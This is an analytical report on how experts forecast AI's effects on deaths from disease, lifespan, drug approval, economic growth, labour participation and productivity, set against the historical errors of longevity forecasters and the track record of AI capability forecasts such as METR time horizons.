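About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023. If AI progress is slow, the median expert expects 1.65 million deaths in 2050, a fall of 34%, or about 1.5% a year. If it is rapid, the median expert expects 500,000, a fall of 80%, or about 5.8% a year.

Many panellists blamed these deaths on poverty and weak health systems, so they doubted that AI-discovered treatments would prevent many of them soon. Several thought AI might save lives indirectly by making poor countries richer.

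UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV, estimates that deaths from the disease fell from about 2.1 million in 2004 to 630,000 in 2023, or roughly 6% a year, mainly because poor countries obtained drugs that rich countries had used since the 1990s. A fall as fast as the rapid case is therefore possible, but the fall in HIV deaths depended on paying for known drugs and delivering them.

A discovery could do more against tuberculosis. The disease killed 1.23 million people in 2024, according to Metaculus' *Frontiers Disease Prevention Report 2026* (2026). The only approved vaccine is more than a century old and gives little protection to adolescents and adults, who spread most of the disease. Researchers are already developing two new vaccines. If either works well, deaths could fall far below the slow forecast regardless of progress in AI, and it would be hard to tell how much of the fall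 was due to AI.

### A century of biology in ten years

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a far bolder forecast in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He expected it to prevent Alzheimer's and nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan to 150. He called these predictions guesses and said he had no rigorous method. At Davos in January 2025, he said that doubling lifespans in five to ten years was "not at all crazy", PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

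The forecast's 5 to 10 years begin only once an AI system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and can direct laboratory work. Amodei thought this could happen as early as 2026, but said it might take much longer.

His argument starts from the observation that a few discoveries drive most progress in biology. He counts about one major discovery a year, such as genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines or the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and credits them with more than half of all progress. He then argues that more talent would produce them at least ten times as fast:

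- The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or lengthy experiments.
- Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s of the bacterial system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes.
- Many began as small projects that nobody expected much from, so money was not the main obstacle.

Most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI could work on hundreds at once. Amodei limits his forecast to a tenfold speed-up because some experiments have to follow others, and cells and animals take time to grow.

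Many biologists have long doubted that AI can do this much. As Amodei reports, they say that it can analyse data better but cannot produce more data or improve its quality. He replies that powerful AI would act as a biologist, designing experiments and instructing robots or people to run them. That answers the objection about data but not the problem of time. Animal experiments can take months, and human studies can take years or decades. McCarty also discusses what limits biology in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to Amodei's essay.

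Demographers have a stronger objection to the lifespan of 150, based on death rates. Amodei says that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so a century of progress squeezed into a decade would double it again. But much of the first doubling came from fewer children dying, a gain rich countries can't repeat. American death rates above age 65 fell by about half over the century, and by the Gompertz rule, halving them again would add about seven years.

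Raising life expectancy from 79 to 150 by cutting death rates by the same proportion at every age would require every rate to fall to about 1/1,200 of its present level. An 80-year-old who now has a 5% chance of dying within the year would have a chance of about 4 in 100,000, which is lower than a child's today.

Slowing ageing is the other route, and Amodei agrees that doubling lifespan would need it. In Gompertz's formula, this means reducing β, the rate at which the risk of death rises with age. If β halves from 0.10 to 0.05 at age 30, a person who would have lived another 50 years on average lives about another 87, to about 117. Reaching 150 requires β to fall to about a third of its normal value. Olshansky's 2024 argument that medicine cannot add many years without slowing ageing rests on similar arithmetic.

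The evidence that drugs can slow ageing comes mostly from animals. Amodei cites drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. The same proportional gain would raise human life expectancy from 79 to between 99 and 119. The *Longevity Bulletin* (2026) of the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), the British professional body, includes a more hopeful article by the gerontologist Richard Faragher and Guy Coughlan, who works in finance. They describe twelve known mechanisms of ageing and argue that some existing drugs may already act on them. They think it one-sided to assume that such treatments are decades away.

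A trial of an ageing drug would still take a very long time if researchers had to wait for participants to die. Amodei thinks the most important missing tool is a reliable biological measure of ageing, which would let researchers see within a few years whether a drug works. Without one, they can't run the many quick rounds of testing that his timetable requires.

His cancer figures also go beyond what his argument supports. He says cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year and thinks cuts of 95% or more are possible. At that rate, a century of progress would cut death rates by 87%, and a 95% cut would take almost 150 years.

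### From a discovery to fewer deaths

A drug lowers a national death rate only after researchers discover it, test it in people, get it approved and persuade doctors and patients to use it. Statins, which lower cholesterol, show how long each step can take. The Japanese biochemist Akira Endo found the first one in 1973. American regulators approved a statin in 1987, after the manufacturer had suspended its trials for several years because a related drug seemed to cause tumours in dogs. A large Scandinavian trial showed in 1994 that statins reduce deaths from all causes among people with heart disease. By 2011–12 about a quarter of Americans over 40 were taking one.

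The drugs took 14 years to go from discovery to approval, seven more to be shown to save lives, and another 17 or 18 to come into widespread use. AI might have shortened the first step a great deal. It would have shortened the second less, because a trial has to run until enough people in the untreated group have died.

Even a successful drug adds little to average life expectancy. Faragher and Coughlan cite a study of men who start statins at 50 to prevent a first heart attack. They gain seven months on average, but 93% of them gain nothing and the other 7% gain more than eight years each.

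Drugs for high blood pressure did more. Doctors had often regarded the condition as a natural part of ageing, and took it seriously only from the 1960s, after actuaries had identified it as a major risk. In trials the drugs cut strokes by 35% to 40% and heart attacks by 20% to 25%. American death rates fell by 57% for stroke and 63% for coronary heart disease between 1979 and 2007, partly because of these drugs.

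Those are falls of 3% to 3.5% a year over almost three decades for some of the country's leading causes of death. Death rates from all causes fell by only about 1% a year in the same period, because death rates from other diseases fell more slowly. To match the panel's rapid case, AI would have to do roughly twice as well as medicine did then, and sustain that for much longer.

Amodei expects the drugs he forecasts to move faster than this. He argues that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect the benefit. Regulators approved the Covid-19 vaccines in nine months, and he thinks a very effective drug could go from start to finish in about a year. He also points out that patients generally get medicines once they exist. The vaccines are a good precedent for acute infections, where a trial shows within months who falls ill,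 but a poor one for heart disease, dementia or ageing, where the harm builds up over decades.

### AI-discovered drugs in late 2026

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027. In a trial, it completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients in 16 weeks, compared with 14% for Sotyktu, a rival pill.

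People disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and the industry has no agreed threshold for the label. Either way, psoriasis kills few people, so the first approval will hardly affect life expectancy. The drug may not reach many patients quickly either. Sotyktu, a similar psoriasis drug, has been available since 2022, but its worldwide sales were only $291 million last year.

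Few AI-discovered drugs have reached human trials. Those that have been tested in people do better than traditional drugs in phase 1, which tests safety in small groups, but Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, warns that this advantage may not last into later phases. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug candidate for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but it did not get past an early trial.

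The FDA's rough figures show why success in phase 1 counts for little by itself:

| Phase | Question | Length | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe? | Several months | 70% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | 33% |
| 3 | Does it beat the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

Together, these pass rates give a drug entering trials about a 6% chance of passing all three phases. If every AI drug passed phase 1, the chance would rise only to about 9%. Doubling the pass rate in phase 2, where drugs fail because they do not treat the disease, would raise the chance to about 13%. The best early sign that AI is improving medicine would therefore be a higher pass rate in phase 2.

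The three phases of clinical trials take about two to seven years. Bilodeau notes that a new drug can take up to 15 years, including the laboratory work before the trials and the review after them. Drugs that AI designs in 2030 would mostly reach patients in the late 2030s or the 2040s, unless companies and regulators shorten the trials.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Forecasters can go wrong by skipping the later steps, as Geoffrey Hinton did in 2016 when he advised people to stop training radiologists. He assumed that hospitals would need far fewer radiologists once AI could read scans better than they could.

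Hospitals have hired more radiologists. American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. *The New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic, one of the country's largest hospital groups, employed about 55% more radiologists that year than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

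Software did become good at many narrow tasks, such as spotting a particular abnormality on one kind of scan. But radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors, carry out some procedures and take legal responsibility for the report. Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans, because results come back sooner.

Hinton may yet prove right that AI will reduce the need for radiologists. But a hospital that had followed his 2016 advice to stop training them would have been short of staff, because American doctors train in radiology for about five years after medical school. Those who started in 2016 were ready for work in 2021, when hospitals still needed them.

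### AI in official mortality projections

Official forecasters have not yet added an AI scenario to their mortality projections. The Social Security Administration's three scenarios differ in how fast death rates fall, and none depends on what AI can do. In 2026 the Trustees moved in the opposite direction from the panel's optimists by raising projected death rates for every future year, according to Munnell, who finds the case for the change unpersuasive. The Trustees discuss AI in their economic assumptions but conclude that it is too early to know how it will affect productivity.

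The Trustees' central scenario, in which death rates fall by 0.73% a year, is therefore close to the panel's slow case, and the panel as a whole expects larger gains. In its earlier survey, the average expert gave about half the weight to a moderate scenario. If that scenario leads to a life expectancy of 85 to 95 in 2100, the weighted average of all three scenarios is 87 to 92 years. The Trustees' high-cost scenario implies about 89 under the Gompertz rule. This comparison is rough, partly because the weights may not be true probabilities, but it suggests that the upper end of the Trustees' range is near the middle of what the panel expects.

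Britain's ONS also has no AI variant, but its high variant happens to come close to one. Its long-term improvement rate is 1.9% a year, compared with 2.1% in the panel's rapid case.

British pension schemes and insurers mostly use a separate model from the Continuous Mortality Investigation (CMI), an actuarial research body. According to IFoA's *CMI Model shows further rise in cohort life expectancy* (2026), the latest version keeps the previous method but adds newer data on deaths, which raises life expectancy at 65 by about eight weeks for men and six weeks for women. In *Outlook for mortality improvements at different ages*, Daneel, Bale and colleagues (2026) name two priorities for the CMI's research, its projection methods and its population estimates for the very old, and do not list AI. Users choose the model's long-term rate of mortality improvement, so a pension scheme could build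 an AI scenario by entering a higher rate.

At the same event Andrew Hunt, of the reinsurer Pacific Life Re, hoped that weight-loss drugs would speed up progress among middle-aged people towards the end of the decade. Dan Ryan, of the insurer Just, expected specific new treatments to "overpromise and underdeliver", though unexpected successes such as aspirin and statins might make up for it. Actuaries have some reason for this caution, because British forecasters raised their assumptions in the 2000s just before progress slowed.

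Some in the profession want to go further. In a 2025 Society of Actuaries essay collection, one contributor argues that extending past trends may fail if AI changes what people die of and when. Another suggests consulting experts, watching for early signs and testing how a pension fund or insurer would cope under different AI scenarios. WTW (2025), a consultancy that advises pension schemes, is less sure where large gains in life expectancy would come from now that fewer people smoke.

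## Forecasts of what AI will do to growth and work

Forecasts of AI's economic effects mostly concern two measures. Growth in gross domestic product (GDP) is how fast a country's total output rises, adjusted for inflation. The labour force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, so it falls when people leave work and stop searching.

### The 2026 survey

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts of both measures for the United States between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the invited experts finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those who did not. Reweighting the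 economists' answers to correct for this lowered the growth forecasts a little and made the expected fall in participation larger. It can't correct for a stronger interest in AI among people who chose to answer.

Respondents first forecast what they expected to happen, then gave separate forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI does most mental and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them now. Economists on average gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%.

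The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, both in 2025–2029 and in 2045–2049. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect about 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. If the long-run gap of 0.8 percentage points lasted 25 years, it would make the economy about 22% larger. But growth had averaged 2.4% over the previous five years, so the median economist was forecasting hardly any acceleration.

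Their median for 2025–2029 in the slow scenario was 2.0%, the same as the typical baseline. This suggests they thought AI would add about half a percentage point a year. Many wrote that they did not expect more because electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

### Growth and participation if AI progress is rapid

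The groups differed more about the rapid scenario, especially for the middle of the century:

| Group | Expected growth, 2045–2049 | Growth if AI progress is rapid | One-in-ten chance of more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| AI industry and policy | 3.0% | 5.3% | 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Karger and colleagues summarize the experts' forecast for the rapid case as growth of around 4% a year. The United States grew that fast between 1951 and 1973, but its population was growing faster then, so 4% growth now would raise output per person more quickly. No group's median is close to the 30% a year in Karnofsky's summary table. Most respondents therefore think that AI could outperform people at most tasks without speeding up growth as much as the industrial revolution did.

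The economists expected labour force participation to fall from 62% in early 2026 to 55% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. The yearly rate was last below 60% in the 1960s, before most women had paid jobs. Participation falls to 59.2% even in the slow scenario, because the population is ageing, so rapid progress accounts for 4.2 of the 7 points. Those 4.2 points are about 11 million of the roughly 270 million American adults, which the researchers round to 10 million lost jobs.

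That estimate depends on whether the slow scenario fairly describes a future in which AI changes little. The CBO, which advises the US Congress, expects participation of about 62% in the late 2040s, almost three points above the economists' slow case. If the CBO is right about ageing, the economists' 55% forecast is probably too low, though the gap between their scenarios could still be correct.

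A smaller workforce also slows growth. If the share of adults in the workforce falls from 62% to 55% over 24 years, the workforce shrinks by about 0.5% a year relative to the adult population. Output per hour therefore has to grow faster than GDP to meet the economists' GDP forecast, and they forecast that it would grow 4.0% a year in the rapid scenario, about twice the recent rate.

The economists expected unemployment to be only 6% in 2050 even in the rapid scenario, because most people who lost work would stop looking for it. Amodei has suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within about five years. The economists were far from certain, and their combined forecasts for the rapid scenario give about a one-in-seven chance that labor force participation would be below 45% in 2050.

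### What the experts disagree about

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues found the reverse. They measured the variance of the economists' forecasts, a standard measure of spread, and split it in two:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

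The first part is about what AI of a given ability would do to the economy. The second is about which scenario will arrive. They then divided each part into the uncertainty of individual forecasters and the disagreement between them:

| Source of variance | Growth, 2025–2029 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about AI's effects | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about AI's effects | 16.1% | 39.7% |
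| Uncertainty about which scenario arrives | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario arrives | 0.3% | 0.2% |

In the growth forecasts, economists' disagreement about AI's effects was about 50 times as large as their disagreement about AI progress. But most of the variance came from economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts.

The scenarios account for only about 5% of the total variance. If a scenario has probability p and growth is d points higher in it than otherwise, the variance between scenarios is p(1 − p)d². Here p is 0.14 and d is about 1, which gives 0.12, compared with a total variance of about 2.2.

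The result therefore depends on the economists' belief that rapid AI progress would add only about one percentage point to growth. If they had expected it to add five, with everything else unchanged, the scenarios would account for nearly 60% of the variance. Cunningham could still be right about people who expect very large effects from capable AI.

The method also treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one, so some disagreement about AI progress counts as disagreement about its effects. This has little effect because the economists' growth forecasts for the two differ by only 0.6 points, which would move about 3% of the variance. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may also have imagined different kinds of AI under the same label, for example with better or worse robots. They also think experts may have anchored on the historical data shown in the survey, keeping their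 forecasts too close to past growth.

### The expert panel's 5%

In June and July 2026, the median expert on LEAP's panel, which covers several fields, expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The economists in the survey had forecast 3.5%. Growth in these economies has been about 2% a year over the past two decades.

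The most likely reason is that different people answered. Only about a fifth of LEAP's experts are economists. In the survey, respondents from AI companies and AI policy forecast growth of 5.3% and gave a one-in-ten chance of growth above 9.3%. That is very close to the forecast of LEAP's median expert, who gave the same chance of growth of at least 10%.

The questions also differed, but that should, if anything, have made the panel's figure lower. The panel forecast growth in all advanced economies, which have recently grown more slowly than the United States alone. It also forecast a single year, 2050, while the survey asked for a five-year average.

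The panel's opinion may also have changed. Karger and colleagues found that LEAP's economic forecasts from February 2026 differed little from their own, although LEAP's panellists thought rapid AI progress more likely. Some panellists may have raised their growth forecasts as AI improved during the spring.

The experts did not expect poorer countries to gain as much. Emerging and developing economies grew by 4.4% in 2025, and the median expert expected growth of close to 6% in 2050 even if AI progressed rapidly. Some panellists argued that AI and robots could bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off poorer countries' usual route from low-productivity to high-productivity work.

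### AI in official growth projections

In its February 2026 projections, the CBO added 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 2026 and 2036 to account for AI, according to *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, from the think tank AEI. That would make output about 1% higher after ten years than it would have been without AI (Fortune, 2026).

The CBO's estimate is clearly near the bottom of the range that Karger and colleagues cite, though the studies measure productivity in slightly different ways. The figures run from 0.07 points a year, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to as much as 1.3 points a year, in an OECD study of countries where many jobs are exposed to AI.

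The CBO also expects other changes to offset the gain. It halved its forecast of population growth to 0.3% a year, partly because of lower immigration, and a slower-growing workforce produces less. The CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that the economy will grow by an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036, while the Trump administration expects 3.0%.

Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank whose report Huxiu (2026) summarizes, says that each 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth changes the federal deficit by about $300 billion over a decade. By this rule, the CBO's allowance for AI would make the deficit about $300 billion smaller than if AI added nothing. The half a point a year that the surveyed economists seem to expect would make it roughly $1.5 trillion smaller.

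Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), assumes a larger effect that builds up slowly. Its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (November 2025) projects that AI will add 0.2 points to annual productivity growth by 2030. The OBR thought the boost over these five years would be smaller than the one from computers and the internet before 2008. According to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025), the OBR also said AI could add up to 0.8 points within ten years, mostly in the second half of the decade.

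If the effect grows evenly to 0.2 points, output per hour in 2030 will be only about 0.6% higher than without AI. Most of the effect the OBR thinks possible would therefore come after its main forecast ends. In October 2026, the OBR left its forecast for underlying productivity growth in 2030 unchanged.

### British productivity forecasts after 2008

The OBR has reason to be careful, because for most of its existence it has expected a recovery in productivity that did not come. Output per hour in Britain grew by 2.1% a year between 1998 and 2007, before the financial crisis, but by only 0.6% a year from 2010 to 2019 and 0.4% from 2020 to 2024, on the figures available in 2025. A forecaster who expected the old pace to return in 2010 would have put output per hour nearly 8% too high after five years.

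The OBR, founded in 2010, lowered its forecasts several times, including a cut of 0.5 points in November 2017. It then assumed that total factor productivity growth, the part of growth that does not come from more work or more equipment, would recover to halfway between its averages before and after the crisis. The halfway point for output per hour is about 1.35% a year, and in March 2025 the OBR was still forecasting 1.3% for 2029. That month, it acknowledged in *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* (2025) that its successive forecasts had been too optimistic.

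In November 2025 the OBR cut its medium-term forecast for productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0%. The Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters* had already called a downgrade overdue and noted that the OBR had not changed this judgement significantly for eight years. The law requires the OBR to assess its own accuracy at least once a year (*Forecast evaluation report*, 2026), so it could not have overlooked its errors, but these checks did not quickly remove the bias.

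The OBR had reason to wait. Productivity had rebounded after earlier shocks, and early data after the pandemic seemed to show it rising towards the forecast, but later data did not. The OBR now attributes much of the weakness to lasting changes, such as stagnant trade and slower gains in finance, manufacturing and technology.

In September 2026 the ONS published a new method of counting hours worked, which allows for more annual leave. By this method, people had worked fewer hours than previously estimated, so output per hour had grown faster. OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) gives average growth in output per hour from 2010 to 2024 as 1.0% a year instead of 0.4%, and says that some of the OBR's old forecasts now look less over-optimistic.

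This only partly excuses the forecasters, because growth in output per worker, the figure that matters for wages and tax revenue, barely changed, from 0.6% to 0.7% a year. But the episode shows that a productivity forecast can look wrong partly because the outcome was measured badly. The OBR finished its October 2026 forecast before it could use the new data. It expects productivity growth to slow to 0.7% in 2027, largely because of high energy prices, and to reach 1.1% in 2031.

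### Productivity in 2026

American data do not yet show the acceleration that the rapid scenario requires. Output per hour grew 2.5% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to the CSIS report that Huxiu summarizes. Total factor productivity rose only 0.07% over the same period, on a San Francisco Federal Reserve measure that adjusts for how intensively companies use their workers and equipment. The surveyed economists expected output per hour to grow 2.0% a year in the late 2020s, 2.5% if AI progress is moderate and 3.2% if it is rapid.

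Productivity is still growing faster than it did before the pandemic, at 2.4% a year since 2022 compared with 1.3% in 2013–2019, by Luck's figures. He attributes the rise to companies that kept more workers than they needed during the pandemic and later needed fewer for the same output. When he compared industries, this explained the gains, while none of six measures of AI use did. Federal Reserve staff similarly conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that AI's effect on national productivity is small so far and that the causes of the recent improvement probably predate generative AI. Most companies use AI little or not at all. Pethokoukis (2026), in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI Revolution*, accepts this but expects the gains to come later.

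AI has had a clearer effect on investment. Carollo and colleagues report that spending on data centres and the chips inside them has risen sharply, and that prices of parts such as memory chips have also risen. This spending goes to building AI systems, so it is weak evidence of how much more people will produce by using them.

British figures are equally hard to interpret. Output per worker in information and communications grew 7.6% a year between late 2024 and mid-2026, up from 5.6% before the pandemic. But growth also rose from 1.1% to 3.2% in hotels and restaurants, where AI has probably changed little. In September 2026 about 30% of British businesses said they used some form of AI, twice the share two years earlier.

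Evidence about jobs is also mixed. Karger and colleagues cite an American study in which employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to others. A Danish study found a similar decline but no strong link to whether employers had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

Even a large gain on one task may add little to output, because the task is only part of the work. Suppose that writing code takes up a share s of the time needed for a software release, and that AI makes it three times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. Releases then become faster by a factor of

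1 / (1 − s + s/3)

If coding is a third of the work, a team could release only about 29% more software in the same time. Even instant coding would raise releases by only 50%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and approve it.

Economists who expect modest growth from capable AI are in effect applying this reasoning to the whole economy. It is persuasive for today's AI, which speeds up only some tasks, but weaker for the rapid scenario, in which AI could also do the testing and most other work. The slow steps would then be those that people keep for themselves, such as approving a product or deciding to buy it. Nobody has good data on how much of the economy depends on those steps.

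## Which errors in the longevity forecasts recur in AI forecasts

Six errors account for most of the misses in the longevity forecasts. The table gives a typical case of each and shows whether AI forecasters make the same error when they forecast capabilities and when they forecast effects.

| Error | Longevity case | AI capability forecasts | AI effect forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short or unrepresentative base period | Flat mortality among European men in the 1960s | Yes, in both directions | Yes, for long-run growth |
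| Ceiling argued from known mechanisms | 85 years, proposed in 1980 and 1990 | Seldom | Yes, in some growth estimates |
| Target that bends the trend | Britain's 1.1% a year | Yes | Yes, sometimes upwards |
| Anchoring on the last forecast | US figure for the 2050s, almost unchanged in two decades | Little | Yes, on outdated figures |
| Ranges too narrow | 1 of 29 US ranges contained the outcome | Yes | Too early to tell |
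| No published error record | US agency, until 2015 | No | Partly |

### Base periods

In the early 1970s the European offices gave 15 or 20 years of flat mortality among men more weight than a century of decline. AI forecasters run a similar risk because their whole record is short and its pace has changed. The best-known series is METR's time horizon, which METR usually reports at 50% success. In August 2025 the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated how long it took to double over three different periods. *METR Time Horizons*, a later analysis, puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year, which means doubling every 110 days or so. In January 2026 the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours. Each pace gives a different figure for a year later:

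| Pace | Doubling time | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 210 days | 17 hours |
| 2024 | 185 days | 20 hours |
| 2025, to August | 135 days | 33 hours |
| Tenfold a year | 110 days | 50 hours |

After only one year, the highest forecast is three times the lowest.

On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that AI time horizons would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, a little above the long-run trend. Seven weeks later, METR had measured a new model's horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative.

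Even a trend fitted to all the available data can underestimate progress. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers tasks that a model must answer without first writing out its reasoning. The team had fitted a trend to data from 2019 to April 2026, which predicted a horizon on these tasks of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Later in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached a horizon of between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes.

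Forecasters who assumed a steep pace have also been wrong. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within about two years. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. So the choice of base period matters at least as much in AI as in longevity, but it has not biased every forecast in the same direction.

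### Ceilings and targets

Few AI forecasters now argue that capabilities have a ceiling. The closest recent case is the LEAP panellists who thought that solving the Millennium problems required concepts the AI of the time could not produce, about a year before AI solved two of them. A benchmark's maximum score limits only what the test can measure.

Ceilings are more common in forecasts of growth. Some economists list the tasks that current AI can do, estimate the saving on each and add up the savings. Louis Dublin calculated his 1928 limit in a similar way, from the lowest death rates he thought possible at the time. Karger and colleagues review several of these growth estimates. Acemoglu estimates a gain of only 0.07 percentage points a year because he judges that most tasks AI can now affect are of low value or can't yet be automated reliably. The Penn Wharton Budget Model projects that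 AI will raise GDP by a total of 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075.

This method is reasonable for ten years, because companies adopt new tools slowly. It is much weaker for 2075, because an estimate for that year has to assume that the list of tasks AI can do will grow little in half a century. A similar assumption about longevity proved wrong when Japanese women's life expectancy passed 85.

AI forecasters also project that current trends will slow. The LEAP panel's two medians for the time horizon imply that its doubling time will lengthen from seven months to roughly three years. *METR Time Horizons* also predicts a slowdown, in 2026 or 2027, but gives a cause. Much of the recent speed came from spending more computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Companies can increase that spending quickly while it is a small share of their computing budget,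 but not once it is a sizable one. This forecast may be wrong, but others can check it by watching how companies use their computing power. The European offices seldom offered anything so testable when they assumed that mortality trends would slow.

In forecasts of economic effects, assuming a target has sometimes caused the opposite error. Britain's OBR assumed for years that productivity growth would climb halfway back to its pace before the financial crisis, and its forecasts were too high. Using a target therefore doesn't in itself make a forecast cautious, because the direction of the error depends on whether the target is above or below the current trend.

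### Anchoring

The US Trustees now project a life expectancy of 81.7 in 2056, the same figure their 2000 to 2003 reports implied. Forecasters of AI capabilities have revised their views much faster. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that beat humans at every task moved 13 years closer, and Cotra revised her view in seven weeks. The LEAP panel is steadier. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that over nine months, 15% of panellists raised their rating of AI's impact by more than one point on a ten-point scale and 11% lowered it by as much.

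Anchoring on an old starting figure is easier to find. Forecasters of AI company revenue for the end of 2025 started from a total of $4.7 billion, which included an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* puts the correct total for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the old total, and the same growth from the correct total gives about $22 billion. Revenue reached $30.4 billion, 4.8 times the correct 2024 total. The old figure therefore explains at most 40% of the miss, and most of the miss came from underestimating growth.

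### Ranges

Only one of the 29 ranges that American actuaries gave for men's life expectancy at 65 in 2010 contained the actual figure. AI researchers did little better in 2022, when eight of the nine milestones that came early fell outside the range they considered 90% likely.

A short record should produce wide ranges. Suppose a series moves each year by a steady amount plus a random shock, and that the typical size of a shock is σ. A forecaster who estimates the steady amount from m past years and projects h years ahead will have a typical error of

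σ × √(h + h²/m)

The first term under the root comes from future shocks and the second from estimating the trend imperfectly. With 160 years of data, a forecast ten years ahead has a typical error of about 3.3σ. With seven years of data, the error is 50% larger, at 4.9σ, even if the shocks are no bigger. The formula also assumes that the trend never changes, which was false for both life expectancy and AI, so a realistic range should be wider still.

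Measurement error adds to the uncertainty. METR's 95% interval for the model with a 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the benchmark had few tasks long enough to test it. If errors in the horizon are symmetrical in percentage terms, the corresponding 60% interval spans a factor of about 2.9. Cotra's forecast for the best model at the end of the year ran from 15 hours at the 20th percentile to 40 at the 80th, a factor of 2.7. Her range was therefore no wider than the uncertainty in measuring a single existing model, though she gave it before the benchmark had come so close to its limit.

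Nobody can yet check the accuracy of the ranges in forecasts of AI's long-term effects, such as the economists' estimate of a one-in-ten chance that economic growth would exceed 7% in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid.

### Published error records

AI forecasters have done much better than the longevity agencies at publishing their errors. The US Social Security Administration published its first systematic comparison of forecasts and outcomes in 2015, after outsiders had published theirs. Epoch AI scored a set of one-year forecasts soon after the year ended, and the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario line by line in less than a year. The AI Futures Project counted its forecast of OpenAI's annualized revenue as a hit, since it had predicted $18 billion and the actual figure reached about $20 billion. It also admitted that a graph it published in 2025 contained an error.

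Outsiders such as the AI Forecast Ledger track the accuracy of company leaders' forecasts. Publishing errors helps only if the forecaster then changes the method. For example, the OBR reviews its forecasts every year but was slow to change its method for productivity.

### Two trends that disagree

Longevity forecasters did better by extending the trend than by arguing for a ceiling, at least until about 2010. Whether they extended the trend in death rates or in life expectancy made little difference, because the Gompertz rule links the two.

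In AI, no such rule connects the trend in capability to trends in the economy and health. METR's time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is about a thousandfold rise in six years. The American economy has recently grown by about 2.4% a year, and life expectancy in 2024 was about the same as in 2014. Six more years at the old doubling time would take the horizon from five hours to about 6,000, so AI could complete, half the time, a software project that takes one person three years. Six more years of the same economic growth would make the American economy about 15% larger.

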